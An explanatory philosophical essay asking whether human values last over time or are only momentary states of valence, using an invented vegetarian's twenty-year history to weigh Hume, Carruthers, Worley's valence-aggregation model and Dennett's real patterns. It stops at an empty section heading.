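# Do human values persist over time, or are there only momentary states of valence?

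## What does it mean for a value to persist?

People usually speak of their values as things they hold for years. A woman who says she values honesty or animal welfare means something that was true of her last spring and will still be true next week. On a rival view, nothing like this lasts. At each moment some things seem good to her and others bad, she acts, and "her values" is a name she later gives to the pattern. The disagreement is partly about metaphysics (what it takes for anything to last) and partly about psychology. In its present form it comes from people working on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. They need to know what a machine would be learning if it learned a person's values.

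An invented case shows where the two views differ. Ruth stops eating meat at 20 because she has read that it is bad for her heart. By 30 she has seen how farmers raise pigs, and she avoids meat for the animals' sake. She would refuse bacon even if her doctor recommended it. At 40 she seldom thinks about either reason. She buys her usual groceries, and when the neighbours grill lamb she sometimes badly wants some but eats lentils anyway. Has Ruth held one value for twenty years, three in succession, or none that lasts?

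There is a case for each answer. A friend who cooks for her would count one value, because the menu hasn't changed. Someone who asks for her reasons would find a concern for health, then a concern for animals, and then little more than routine. Someone who could observe only her mind each evening would find thoughts, pangs and cravings, few of which outlast the meal.

### The terms

A value, in the broad sense, is something a person cares about in a way that guides her choices. Gordon Seidoh Worley, the alignment writer whose posts started this debate, gives nearly the same definition in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020), where values are loosely "stuff people care about" and use to make decisions. He deliberately includes preference, taste and intention. Ruth's health at 20 and the animals at 30 fit this definition easily. Her habit at 40 fits less well, because it guides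 her choices but she may not care about it much. The psychologist Solomon Asch would have excluded it. *Ecological Values Theory* reports his view that values are the standards by which people judge their desires, habits and preferences, and should not be confused with the things judged.

A preference ranks one option or outcome above another, such as lentils above lamb. It can be general ("I prefer vegetarian food") or tied to the occasion ("right now I would rather have the lamb"), and at 40 both may be true of Ruth. According to Worley, general preferences can turn out inconsistent, while an observer can infer little from preferences tied to the moment about what the person would want in a new situation. Values and preferences also don't correspond one to one. Concern for health and concern for animals both favor lentils over lamb, so Ruth's reasons can change completely while her dinners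 stay the same.

Valence is how good or bad something seems to a mind at a moment, as a feeling or as a signal in the brain. The smell of the grill has positive valence for Ruth. Worley's *Values, Valence, and Alignment* quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who compares valence to perception. In his view, pain makes something seem bad without the sufferer needing a concept of badness, much as an animal can tell thirty dots from forty without having the concept of thirty. So eating lamb can seem good to Ruth without her judging that it would be good.

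The craving is also an occurrent state, a mental state that is happening now. It starts at seven and is gone by eight. A disposition is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in certain ways, and it exists even when it is not showing. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing has struck it, and Ruth is disposed to refuse meat even while she is asleep. Much of the argument about lasting values depends on this distinction, since nobody claims that occurrent states last for years.

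### Four tests of sameness

Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, from qualitative identity, which is being exactly alike. Ruth at 40 is numerically the same woman as Ruth at 20, though far from exactly like her. Similarly, a value of hers persists from 20 to 40 if it is numerically the same value at both ages, even if it changed in between. We can't observe a value continuously, so we need a test for whether it is the same one, and at least four are available.

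By the object test, a value stays the same as long as it is about the same thing. When choosing what to eat, Ruth cared about her heart at 20, about animals at 30, and about nothing in particular at 40, so by this test two values guided her diet in turn, and then none did. Avoiding meat doesn't count as a single value she held throughout, because at 20 it was only a means to a healthy heart. But she presumably still cared about her heart at 30 and 40, so her concern for health may have persisted after it stopped determining what she ate.

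The ranking test is easier to apply. Ruth ranks lentils above lamb at all three ages, so by this test she has one value. Whether the ranking lapses for an hour when the neighbours light the grill depends on whether we infer it from her feelings or from what she eats. But the result depends heavily on how few foods the test compares. Suppose a shop starts selling meat grown from cells, which is just as fatty but requires no slaughter. Ruth at 20 would refuse it, Ruth at 30 might welcome it, and Ruth at 40 would walk past because it isn't on her list. Nobody ever offered her any, so twenty years of dinners could not have revealed the difference. Worley counts such latent preferences among the problems with inferring preferences from behaviour.

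We can test whether the disposition behind Ruth's refusals stays the same by asking what would end them. At 20, a convincing study showing that red meat is safe would have done so. At 30, such a study would not move her, and only evidence that pigs do not suffer would. At 40, neither would change her shopping very soon, though moving to another town might. That looks like three dispositions with the same visible effect. Her cravings don't count against any of them, since a disposition can exist while something else pulls the other way. But the test assumes that a single thing underlies the refusals at each age. In *Ah Motiva 2*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) doubts that human values are built this way, and describes "one human value" as many elements without a clean border around them rather than a single piece of brain, concept or plan. If that is right, parts of Ruth's concern at 30 probably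 survive in her habit at 40 while other parts have gone, and the test can only give an answer in degrees.

Under the commitment test, a value stays the same for as long as the person acknowledges it as one continuing commitment of her own. Suppose Ruth regards what she did at 20 as dieting, and counts herself a vegetarian only from the day she made up her mind about the pigs. At 40 she says that she stands by that decision, though she rarely thinks of it, and that her cravings don't change it. Then she has had two commitments, and the second has lasted through the habit and every evening of grilled lamb. The test's weakness is that people misremember, so Ruth may be giving her past more unity than it had.

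Depending on the test, the same twenty years contain two values and a gap, one value, three values, or two values, one of which is still going. Anyone who claims that Ruth's values did or did not last needs to say which test they are using.

### How anything lasts

Philosophers have long asked what it means for ships, rivers and people to persist. In David Lewis's 1986 terminology, quoted in *Persistence and Change*, a thing persists if it exists, somehow or other, at various times. It endures if it is wholly present at each of those times, as when all of Ruth was at the table ten years ago and all of her is there tonight. It perdures if it has a different part at each moment, as a football match has a first half and a second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persistence in Time* notes that perdurance is still a form of persistence, because the momentary parts make up a whole that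 lasts. On the stage view, ordinary objects do not persist at all, and "Ruth" refers to a momentary stage with close causal relations to earlier and later stages. A value, if it is anything, is more like a prolonged state or a process than a material object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* (2004), most parties to the dispute agree that processes and events have temporal parts, whatever they think about people. A few argue that processes endure, because the same walk can speed up. A defender of lasting values can therefore grant that only a momentary state is present at any moment, as long as the states are connected closely enough to count as one thing.

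In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume doubted that a person's mental states are united in any such way. His doubt about the self is the model for the doubt about values. He starts from the principle that every genuine idea derives from an impression (something felt or perceived). People take the self to stay the same through a whole life, so the impression behind the idea would have to stay the same too, but no impression does. Pain and pleasure, grief and joy follow one another and never all occur together. When Hume looks inward, he finds only some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and he concludes that a person is a "bundle or collection of different perceptions". He thinks nearly everyone believes otherwise because the mind passes so easily along a series of resembling and causally connected perceptions that it mistakes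 the series for a single unchanging object.

Hume's argument about the self applies almost unchanged to Ruth's vegetarianism. When she looks inward, she finds a thought about cholesterol, a pang about a pig, and a craving, but never the value. Her memory moves easily across two decades of similar dinners, so she concludes that one thing persisted through them all. The weakness is that this search covers only occurrent states. If a value is a disposition, introspection would not reveal it, so failing to find it proves little. Hume accepted that he did not exist in sound sleep, when he had no perceptions, but few people would say that Ruth stops being a vegetarian when she falls asleep.

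Hume's examples of things that people call "the same" match the tests above fairly well. A ship keeps its identity through many repairs because its parts serve a common end, which resembles the object test. When a noise stops and starts again, the sounds merely resemble each other, like Ruth's rankings on different evenings. Only their cause is numerically the same, and the disposition test concerns that kind of cause. When a brick church falls down and the parish rebuilds it in stone and in a modern style, people call it "the same church", though the two buildings share only their relation to the parishioners. That is close to Ruth's commitment, where her acknowledgement remains though her reasons and feelings may all have changed. Hume thought that disputes about such cases are "merely verbal", except where somebody invents a hidden principle to hold the parts together. If the same goes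 for values, then how many Ruth has had is partly a choice of words, and the real question is whether we assume something extra behind the dinners when we speak of her lasting value. Hume was uneasy with his own result, and in an appendix published soon afterwards he called his account of what connects the perceptions very defective.

### "A post hoc reification in human ontology"

Worley posed the question about values in this form in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, around the turn of 2020. He proposes a model in which the brain computes values from valence. One limitation he lists is that the model gives a "slice-in-time view" of values and doesn't include persistent ones. He adds that this may not be a real limitation, because there may be no persistent values and the notion of one may be "a post hoc reification in human ontology".

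"Post hoc" is Latin for "after this": the notion comes after the choices it supposedly explains. "Reification" is treating an abstraction or an observed pattern as if it were a thing, such as treating the average taxpayer as a person one could meet. An "ontology" is an inventory of what exists, and "human" restricts it to what people believe exists, which may include things that don't. In Ruth's case, the suggestion is that at 40 she looks back over some 7,300 dinners without meat, notices the pattern, calls it "my vegetarianism", and from then on treats it as the thing that caused the dinners.

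The worry about the noun "value" is older than Worley. The sociologist Quéré recounts that in 1949 John Dewey advised using "value" as an adjective, because he thought that abstract nouns only summarise qualities of experience and can mislead the people who use them. Saying that Ruth found the lentils worth choosing is different from saying that she has a value.

Worley means his "maybe", and says that he and others need to think more about it. Elsewhere in the same post he is less guarded, remarking in passing that preferences which stay fixed over time "don't actually exist". This is hard to assess partly because it involves three different claims that are easy to confuse.

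A model can cover only one moment even if the values it describes last for years. A photograph of Ruth at dinner leaves out the other twenty years, but we wouldn't conclude that they didn't happen. Similarly, an economist can study a single day's shopping and still firmly believe that values last.

The claim that Ruth has only momentary states needs its own argument. A weaker version denies that anything in her mind stays unchanged from age 20 to 40, which many people who believe in lasting values could accept. A stronger version denies that even a well-connected series of states amounts to a single value, which would make it a mistake to believe in persistent values.

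The claim that persistence does not matter for what anyone should do is a claim about reasons, and it does not follow from either of the other two. Suppose that Ruth's vegetarianism is nothing more than a series of moments. A friend planning Saturday's dinner still has good reason to leave out the lamb. Hume called the identity of the mind "fictitious", yet he went on to write about people's present concern for their past and future pains and pleasures. Lasting does not guarantee importance either. A grudge can last forty years, be as real as anything else in a person's mind, and still deserve no weight when she decides what to do.

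## How could values be built from momentary valence?

Worley began to doubt that values last when he tried to model them. He wanted a description of a person's values exact enough for a machine to use, and he started from valence because neuroscientists can, at least in principle, observe it. Valence signals come and go quickly. If Ruth's brain computes her values from them, we can ask which part of the computation, if any, stays in place from one dinner to the next.

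Values can be built from momentary valence only if valence is a single kind of thing. When the neighbours light the grill, Ruth smells the lamb and feels both a pang about animals and some awkwardness about refusing. Her brain can trade these off only if they have something in common.

### Is valence one thing?

Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that valence is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature, like gold, rather than one people made up, like jewellery. Worley quotes much of the evidence for this in *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. Emotions, moods, pains and pleasures all have positive or negative valence. A single brain network seems to process it, with many parts, some deep in the brain and some behind the forehead. Paracetamol dulls physical pain, grief and pleasure, which suggests that the three have something in common. Expectation also affects both pain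 and pleasure, so people feel less pain when they expect it to be milder and enjoy something more when they expect to enjoy it. A moderate pain can even feel pleasant to someone who expected a worse one.

Carruthers also thinks that valence works as a "common currency" for choice, a phrase he takes from neuroscience. A shopper can compare a haircut with a sack of potatoes because both have a price. Similarly, when Ruth imagines each dinner, her brain responds to its features with positive or negative valence and sums the responses, and she tends to pick the dinner with the higher total. Carruthers allows that some decisions skip this tally. An earlier intention can settle the choice, and a goal can produce behaviour without any contribution from her feelings at the time. But he suspects that those intentions and goals came from earlier decisions that valence determined.

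Carruthers (2023) gave up part of this picture in *On Valence*. He now thinks that largely separate brain networks handle positive and negative valence, making them two magnitudes rather than two halves of a line through zero. People can still compare them and trade one against the other, which is why he now prefers "common scale" to "common currency". This change matters little for a theory of choice. It weakens the claim that valence is a single kind more, because "valence" now covers two signals that the brain can compare.

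*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference abstract, goes further and proposes that researchers have conflated the pleasantness or unpleasantness of particular experiences with an abstract estimate of worth that the brain uses to compare unlike options. It cites studies in which valence depends on the sense involved. Cells in the lining of the nose already respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant smells, and most of the brain activity that tracks how good a taste is does not track how good a picture is. It also cites the heavy overlap between brain regions for general-purpose valence and those for comparing options. That overlap proves little, since Carruthers would expect it too if valence and the estimate of worth are the same thing. The findings about taste and smell are harder for him to explain. Araya (2018), in *Against the “non-sensory” view of affective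 valence*, had already argued against the idea that valence is an inner signal separate from perception.

This dispute need not undermine Worley's project. He needs many signals and some way to combine them. The signals could differ a good deal, as long as the brain can put them on one scale by the time Ruth picks up a fork.

### Valence as value, as a sign of value, or as its raw material

On the hedonic account, valence is a felt quality of experience and doesn't represent anything beyond itself. Worley describes this as the view that valence is value. That is a further claim, because a person could hold that badness is part of how pain feels without thinking that people value only feelings. If valence is value, the worth of Tuesday's lentils to Ruth is how good they feel on Tuesday, and they have no other value to her that could last until Wednesday. One problem for the account is that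 valence may not need to be felt. *Pleasure and Desire* classifies the reward signals that sugar and fat in the gut send to deep brain structures as unconscious pleasure. A hedonist could answer that such signals cause pleasure but aren't pleasure themselves, but would then have to explain what the feeling adds if the signals can steer an animal towards sugar without it.

Carruthers holds that valence represents value, much as a fuel gauge represents the petrol in a tank. He argues that natural selection made some things feel good or bad to us, such as food when we are hungry, damage to the body, and signs that other people like us. We learn other responses by association. For example, someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks. Because of this history, good and bad feelings are fairly reliable signs of benefit or harm to the organism, which Carruthers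 calls adaptive value. Valence came to guide choice and learning because it is a reliable sign of adaptive value. On the theories of mental content that he accepts, a signal represents something if it has its role because it is a reliable sign of that thing.

A rival theory treats valence as a command. Barlassina's *Beyond good and bad* defends a version in which each experience carries an instruction about itself, "more of me" or "less of me". If valence drives every decision, this theory implies that every decision aims at getting or avoiding some experience of one's own. Ruth would be refusing lamb to spare herself the pang, and the sheep would matter to her decision only as the cause of the pang. Carruthers objects that such commands should occur near the brain regions that prepare action, whereas valence signals occur elsewhere. He adds that people stare at gruesome accidents, although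 "less of me" should make them look away. The staring is weaker evidence than he suggests, because curiosity might supply a "more" that outweighs the "less". The anatomical argument seems stronger to me, but it works only if motor regions would handle this kind of command.

Worley thinks Carruthers has the explanation backwards, because Carruthers uses value, which is complicated, to explain valence, a simple signal that even a snail may have. Worley calls this a "wrong-way reduction". The objection has some force against the 2018 wording, in which valence represents how good or bad something seems and the nature of goodness is left open. It has less force against the view that valence represents adaptive value, because whether a chicken salad will make someone ill is a biological fact. We can also explain a simple signal by the complicated thing it represents without reducing the signal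 to that thing, as we do when we explain a street map by the city.

Carruthers uses "value" to mean what is good or bad for an organism, while Worley uses it to mean what a person cares about. So valence could both represent what is good for Ruth's body and be what her brain builds her concerns from. Adaptive value does last, since sugar was as useful to a starving child a thousand years ago as it is now. But it can't be the lasting value we are looking for, because Ruth cares about pigs even though sparing them does little for her survival.

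Worley's own view, the constructive account, is that the brain builds values out of valence signals. He finds the hedonic account too direct because it leaves no room for computation between valence and values. He relies on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and passes on the errors. He describes the brain as a loose stack of control systems, each like a thermostat with a set point, and positive valence signals that a system is getting closer to its set point. No single part needs to contain a value. Worley thinks simple valence signals could produce complicated behaviour, much as a sun-centred model of the solar system explains why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, although nothing in the model moves backwards.

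Worley writes that, without the jargon, values are "the experience of computing the aggregation of valence signals". But if values are experiences, Ruth has none while she sleeps, and valence she doesn't feel can't contribute to her values. The formal model is a better statement of his view because it doesn't depend on the word "experience". He calls his argument for the constructive account only a sketch, and he offers the model as a bet that neuroscience will confirm the account.

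### From a perceived dinner to a ranking

Let H be a person and X the set of all world states, where a world state is a complete way things could be. The model has four steps.

1. The person perceives a world state x in her own way. Worley writes the result as H(x).
2. A set of valence functions, Υ, responds to what she perceives. Each function υ in the set takes the perceived state and returns a real number, so υ : H(x) → ℝ. The number is positive if the state is good in the respect that υ tracks, and negative if it is bad.
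3. An aggregation function, α : ℝ^Υ → ℝ, takes the whole list of numbers, one from each valence function, and returns a single number.
4. Chaining these together gives the preference function π(x) = α ∘ Υ ∘ H(x), which we read from right to left: perceive, respond, combine. The person ranks x at least as high as y exactly when π(x) ≥ π(y).

The result is a weak ordering, meaning that it compares every pair of states and allows ties. Because it follows the order of numbers, it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

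Suppose Ruth is 30 and has only three valence functions, for taste, guilt and ease with her host. On Monday she is home alone with lentils and lamb in the fridge. On Saturday she is at a friend's house. He doesn't know she avoids meat and has roasted lamb, but she could ask for his leftover lentils instead. The numbers are invented, and α adds them up.

| What Ruth eats | Taste | Guilt | Ease with host | π |
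|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils at home | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lamb at home | 4 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Lentils at the friend's table | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Lamb at the friend's table | 4 | −5 | 2 | 1 |

Lentils score three points higher than lamb at home on Monday, but lamb scores two points higher than lentils at the friend's table on Saturday, even though the functions are the same. Lamb tastes just as good and produces just as much guilt in both places. The function for ease returns different numbers only because there is a host to offend on Saturday.

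π ranks all four states at once, and that ranking has not changed. Lentils at home come first, lamb at the friend's table comes second, and the other two tie. Ruth's preference seems to reverse only if we record the food and leave out where she eats it.

Worley doesn't specify α, but Ruth's choice depends on it. If her brain counted guilt double, lamb would score −6 at home and −4 at the friend's, and she would choose lentils in both places. Two women could have the same pangs and cravings while only one of them keeps to her diet in company. The difference would lie in how their brains combine the signals, so we might look there for something like a principle.

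The table also treats Ruth's liking for lamb and her guilt about it as the same sort of thing, in keeping with Worley's broad definition of values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticises utility functions (which score outcomes, as π does) and preference orderings on this point, because they make it hard to tell values from other signals. Ruth might say that her guilt (−5) expresses something she stands for, while her liking for lamb (4) is only a temptation. The arithmetic doesn't record that difference, and giving guilt a larger weight wouldn't record it either, because a temptation can also be strong.

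### What Worley takes from Armstrong

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, came up with the method of removing a reversal by describing the situation more fully. Real people's preferences seem to have gaps and loops. A weak ordering forbids both, and Worley had earlier replaced it with a looser relation that allowed them. In *Values, Valence, and Alignment* he returns to the weak ordering because Armstrong's approach seems to him to solve most of the problems.

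Armstrong makes world states conditional on their causal history, so that how a situation came about is part of what a person ranks. If Ruth wants soup after a week of salad and salad after a week of soup, she isn't contradicting herself, because soup after salad and soup after soup are different states. Her preference for soup may come and go, but she might have a constant preference for varied sequences of meals, which would explain why her choices keep changing. Worley's remark that fixed preferences don't exist is based on Armstrong's idea but doesn't follow from it.

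Including the whole past in each state also creates a problem. No state ever occurs twice, so Ruth never faces exactly the same choice again. Any series of dinners then fits some ordering, and no dinner could show whether her preferences had changed. To test for persistence, we have to decide which parts of the past count, and we can't learn that from the ordering.

Worley also takes from Armstrong the idea that preferences are partial. For Armstrong, a partial preference exists inside a person's mental model of the world and compares two situations that differ in only one respect, as in "I would rather be rich than poor." Ruth can prefer a kitchen that doesn't smell of mutton without ranking that kitchen against peace in a distant country. Armstrong plans to collect these partial preferences and combine them into one utility function for a person at roughly a given moment. To do so, he must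 work out what the symbols in the person's mental model refer to, which is a notoriously hard philosophical problem. Worley hopes that measuring valence would replace this problem with problems in neuroscience.

Partial preferences describe people better than a complete ranking does, but they fit poorly with π, which assigns a number to everything. Worley notices this and is unsure whether it is a strength or a fault. Rational choice theory requires a complete ranking, but no brain could work one out, because there are more possible states than any computer could go through.

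### Do the functions last?

Ruth's pang of guilt on Saturday is over by bedtime, but the guilt function that produced it was already in place on Monday. A mathematical function doesn't exist in time, so the question is whether Ruth's brain was, all week, in a state where lamb would have triggered that much guilt. If it was, she had a disposition, which is a value by the previous section's disposition test, and it persisted for at least five days. Worley's comparison with control systems also suggests that values persist. A thermostat's signal is meaningful only because its setting stays the same while the room warms up, though a setting for body temperature is very different from a value like vegetarianism.

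The functions can clearly change over longer periods. According to Carruthers, when something turns out better or worse than expected, the brain adjusts the value it has stored for things of that kind (whether brains store such values is a question for later). For example, a bad chicken salad can change the value stored for chicken salad overnight. But what someone feels can change without the function changing. People who expect a wine to taste good enjoy it more, and we could say either that their response to wine has changed or that they now perceive a better wine.

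Ruth's change of reasons raises the same difficulty. Lamb caused her no guilt at 20, but it did at 30. Perhaps she had acquired a new valence function. Or perhaps she had always had one that responded to suffering, and H changed because she came to see a chop as the product of suffering. In that case, the function lasted through what looked like a change of values. Worley wonders whether the model needs H at all, since the valence functions could act directly on the world and absorb everything subjective. But if we drop H, every relevant fact that Ruth learns about farming changes a function. Her history is the same either way, but one version of the model contains a lasting function that the other lacks.

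There may be no correct dividing line between how Ruth sees the world and what she cares about. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* grants that a narrow notion of caring may be separable from how a person divides up the possibilities, but suggests that no notion broad enough to explain her rational choices is. At 20, Ruth may not have distinguished meals for which an animal died in a shed from other meals. Learning to see the difference and starting to mind it may have been a single change, in which case there is no answer to whether it happened in H or in Υ.

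### Time, ideals and identity

Worley acknowledges that the model leaves out time. It ranks every state at once, as if a brain could look up the best one instantly. Real people compare a few options at a time, and the options change while they think. For example, Ruth's friend may serve the roast while Ruth is still considering it. Worley adds that values exist at particular times because they belong to creatures who live in the world, but he isn't sure whether ignoring this matters in practice.

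A timeless model gives only a slice-in-time view because it includes Ruth's ranking at only one time, though the dinners she ranks can have any date. If it describes how she ranks Saturday's options on Monday, it can't also describe how she ranks them differently when Saturday comes. To include both rankings, we would have to date every part of the model and write π_t(x) = α_t ∘ Υ_t ∘ H_t(x) for each time t. Ruth's whole ranking would then persist from t to t′ if π_t and π_t′ put all states in the same order. A single value could persist even if the ranking changed, as long as one valence function carried over while others changed.

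Worley gives no such dates and no rule for matching a function at one time with a function at another, so we can't use the model to determine whether any of Ruth's values lasted. His suggestion that people apply the label "lasting value" after the event therefore needs support from outside the model.

The model also leaves out idealised values, the ones Ruth would have after more information and reflection. If she feels guilty about eating an egg because she wrongly believes it contained a chick, π counts the guilt in full. Worley replies that ideal values may not exist, or that nobody may be able to compute them. The model also omits personal identity, which he similarly suspects may be a label people apply afterwards. If so, that matters for whether values last, because Ruth can't have held a value for twenty years unless she was the same person throughout.

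### The heroin objection

Suppose we add a fifth row to the table, in which a machine feeds heroin into Ruth's brain for the rest of her life. If the valence functions measure how good it is to be in a state, this row may get a higher total than any dinner. The model would then rank it first, even though Ruth would refuse the machine with horror.

A commenter on Worley's post raised an objection of this kind. Early humans behaved as if they wanted nourishing food and children, modern humans behave as if they want tasty food and sex, and people with a button that delivered heroin might behave as if they wanted heroin. Starting from valence doesn't avoid this dependence on circumstances, because what people learn to want through valence depends on where they grow up. Someone raised on a super-heroin would probably want nothing else. Those of us who weren't can refuse it, and that refusal is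 a genuine preference even though it gives up a great deal of valence. The commenter's explanation is that people's wants are the product of training by valence. A dog trained to fetch the newspaper for biscuits may keep fetching it after the biscuits run out. To discover what people want, we would have to study their behaviour, and Worley would again face the philosophical problems he had hoped to escape.

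Worley answers that looking inside a brain is very different from watching a person from outside. An observer who sees only what Ruth does must assume a lot about how her wants lead to her actions. With a good theory of how valence works in the brain, the observer could assume less and would be less likely to go badly wrong. This is a fair reply to the worry about evidence, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection. Even with a perfect brain scan, a model that ranks states by how good they feel to be in would put heroin at the top.

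The model can avoid that result if valence attaches to thoughts. *Valence & Normativity*, part of a series of posts on valence, describes valence as a function that takes a thought in a particular person's brain and returns a number. The thought of a life on heroin can be repellent even if the life itself would be bliss, so Ruth's refusal follows from her valence now. But this creates a problem for the timeless version of the model, because what Ruth thinks of the machine depends on when she thinks it. After a month attached to it, she might find the thought of staying irresistible. We would also need to explain why the thought repels her today. If the commenter is right, years of earlier valence had already left something in her before anyone mentioned heroin.

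## Are lasting values only labels for past acts?

Earlier valence left something in Ruth that now makes her refuse the heroin, and most people would call it one of her values. Worley had argued that this way of talking is misleading in *Let Values Drift* (June 2019), about six months before he published his formal model. The paper discusses "value drift", a gradual and unwelcome change in what someone values. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, worry that they will care less about other people as they get older. Alignment researchers worry that an AI system that starts out with human values will lose them as it thinks for longer. Worley finds both worries odd, partly because he doubts that there is anything to drift.

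Altruism can't be found in a mind apart from that mind's other thoughts, although the word "drift" suggests that values are separate objects that move from one place to another. On Worley's account, someone who "has" altruism as a value has a brain that responds favourably to a certain pattern. When she does something that fits the pattern, such as giving up a Saturday to help a neighbour move house, her brain senses it as good, and that signal makes her more likely to do similar things again.

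1. When people value things, all that ever happens is particular acts of valuing. At some moment, a brain senses something as good, neutral or bad.
2. People infer "their values" afterwards, from the accumulated effects of many such acts.
3. Whatever people infer in this way is downstream of the acts, and change happens only in the acts.
4. So values themselves neither persist nor drift.

Worley draws this conclusion only about drift, but the same reasoning applies to persistence, because something that doesn't exist can neither drift nor persist.

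He compares talk of drifting values to saying that the drawings of continents drift over geological time. He considers this "sort of true" and harmless as long as people remember what the drawings represent, which he thinks they forget more easily with descriptions of minds than with maps. The comparison is a strange choice, though, because maps of the distant past look different from today's only because the continents really have moved. If "vegetarianism" describes Ruth the way a drawing of Africa depicts Africa, then the word describes something lasting in her.

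### What lies under the pattern?

A chart of earthquakes would be a better example for Worley. Each earthquake is a brief event, and the long belts on the chart appear only after someone has plotted many earthquakes. But the earthquakes fall in belts because of faults underneath, which existed before the first earthquake on the chart. People can discover a cause long after its effects, so even if Ruth works out her values from twenty years of dinners, what she discovers may have existed before most of them.

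Worley could answer that by a value he means only the pattern in a person's acts, not something underlying them, much as July's average temperature is a summary of thirty-one days. But July averages can rise over the decades, and a farmer who says that the summers have got warmer isn't confused. The average can't change unless the days do, so Worley is right that values cannot "directly" drift. Ruth's values can still drift as her acts change.

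His own account also seems to include something that underlies the acts. He calls values "habituations or patterns of action", as if these were the same. A pattern of action is what Ruth does, whereas a habit also helps explain why she does it. If good signals have strengthened her tendency to refuse meat, that tendency existed before tonight's dinner and can outlast it. It can also weaken, which is a fair description of drift. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* also treats values as reifications, in its case of rules of thumb that reliably increase valence over the long term. Such a rule has to last for a while, even if we are wrong to picture it as an object.

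Worley goes further than the claim that only acts of valuing occur, arguing that even these acts don't really change. On this view, we can judge that something has changed only from outside the moment, before or after it. Within the moment there is just valuing, which has no frame to change in. One commenter thought this amounted to saying that actions don't last, so it is hard to say what it would mean for one to change. But a single moment, like the photograph of Ruth at dinner, leaves things out. Seeing change in anything, whether a glacier or a value, takes at least two moments.

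Worley also explains why people would believe in lasting values even if there were none. Judging things good or bad shapes our thoughts before we put them into words, and he suspects that this process makes the resulting judgements seem fixed, so we naturally fear losing them. He may be right about the fear, but if the process keeps reinforcing the same judgements, it would also make them last, and the belief that they last would be partly true.

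### Beliefs, colours and angles

A commenter objected that the argument proves too much. If people don't have altruism because nobody can grab it, then they don't have beliefs, memories or skills either. By the same reasoning, books don't have concepts, objects don't have colours, and shapes don't have total internal angles. Hardly anyone would accept these conclusions, so something must be wrong with the argument.

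In reply, Worley distinguishes existing from being real. For him, something exists if an observer can tell it apart from everything else, so existence depends on the patterns that observers pick out. Reality is the thing in itself, however anyone divides it up. Beliefs, colours and values can all exist, but some correspond to reality more neatly than others. Colour corresponds more neatly than the concepts in a book, because it comes from an interaction between light and our senses, while the concepts need a mind to interpret the ink and paper. Worley doesn't discuss the angles of a triangle, which are probably the hardest item on the list to treat as an observer's contribution.

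This reply avoids the absurd result, but it gives up most of the conclusion. When people say that Ruth has valued animals for ten years, they usually mean it in the same sense as when they say she has believed for ten years that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If values exist in the way that beliefs do, they can also last as beliefs do.

A related comment argued that common sense, economics and ethics don't depend on values being basic parts of the world, so showing that values aren't basic doesn't show that they are only habits. Worley admitted that he couldn't yet explain his reasoning in a way that would convince most people. He described his account as giving a confused word a more consistent meaning. That makes it partly a proposal about how to use the word "value", and we could adopt the proposal without discovering that anything we believed in doesn't exist.

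### Levels of description

In *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, Worley treats preferences as statistical regularities in what a person does, and says that they come causally after decisions. Charlie Steiner, who also writes about alignment, raised a different objection in the comments, that decisions are regularities too.

A physicist who tracked every particle in Ruth's dining room would find no decisions there. To say that she decided against the lamb, we have to describe her as an agent who could have done something else, and that idea isn't part of physics. Her decision and her preference for lentils are both patterns in the behaviour of a physical system. The preference is just described at a slightly higher level, so Steiner concludes that it comes neither before nor after the decisions.

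Traffic jams work in much the same way. A jam is what the cars are doing, described on a larger scale. It can last all morning although no car stays in it for more than ten minutes, and it can move backwards along the motorway while every car in it moves forwards. It also delays drivers, even though it consists only of cars.

This is a serious problem for the claim that only acts of valuing occur. If we count only what the physicist would list, we lose the acts along with the values. If we allow the acts because they help us make sense of what people do, we need a reason not to allow lasting values too. Worley conceded that Steiner was probably right about the causal order, and that he himself had perhaps claimed too much. He still held that we need to understand how neurons produce what people recognise as values, which Steiner can accept. Steiner also agreed that the brain plausibly uses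 valence as a single currency for rating most decisions, but he didn't think this made valence the same as human values.

### Which patterns are real?

Once we allow higher levels of description, we need some way to rule out patterns that people merely imagine. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. His example is a set of rectangles made of black and white dots. A program drew the same broad stripes in each rectangle and then scrambled some of the dots. Where it scrambled only a few, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions is much shorter than listing every dot. In the noisiest rectangle, the dots look random, and no description is shorter than the full list.

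Suppose Ruth ate meat on forty of her 7,300 evenings. Recording every dinner as "meat" or "no meat" takes one bit per dinner, or 7,300 bits. We could instead write "no meat, except on these dates". Picking out one date among 7,300 takes 13 bits, so forty exceptions take 520 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. The second record contains the same information and is about a fourteenth as long. By Dennett's criterion, her avoidance of meat is a real pattern, whether or not anyone notices it.

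Real patterns also help us predict things. Dennett compares an object's centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. Both points are abstract, but an engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict whether it will tip over, while the sock point has no use. Ruth's vegetarianism is like the centre of gravity, since a friend can use it to predict what she will eat on Saturday.

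The criterion doesn't determine how many values Ruth has. "No meat" is enough to describe the record of her dinners. But if the record also includes the articles she reads, the shoes she buys and the petitions she signs, "concern for her heart, later for animals, later habit" takes longer to state but leaves fewer exceptions. Dennett thinks two people can see different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, when there is no fact about which of them is right. So the number of Ruth's values may depend on what we want to predict. The friend needs only the simple pattern, while a company that wants to sell her meat grown from cells needs the more complicated one.

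### When the label becomes a cause

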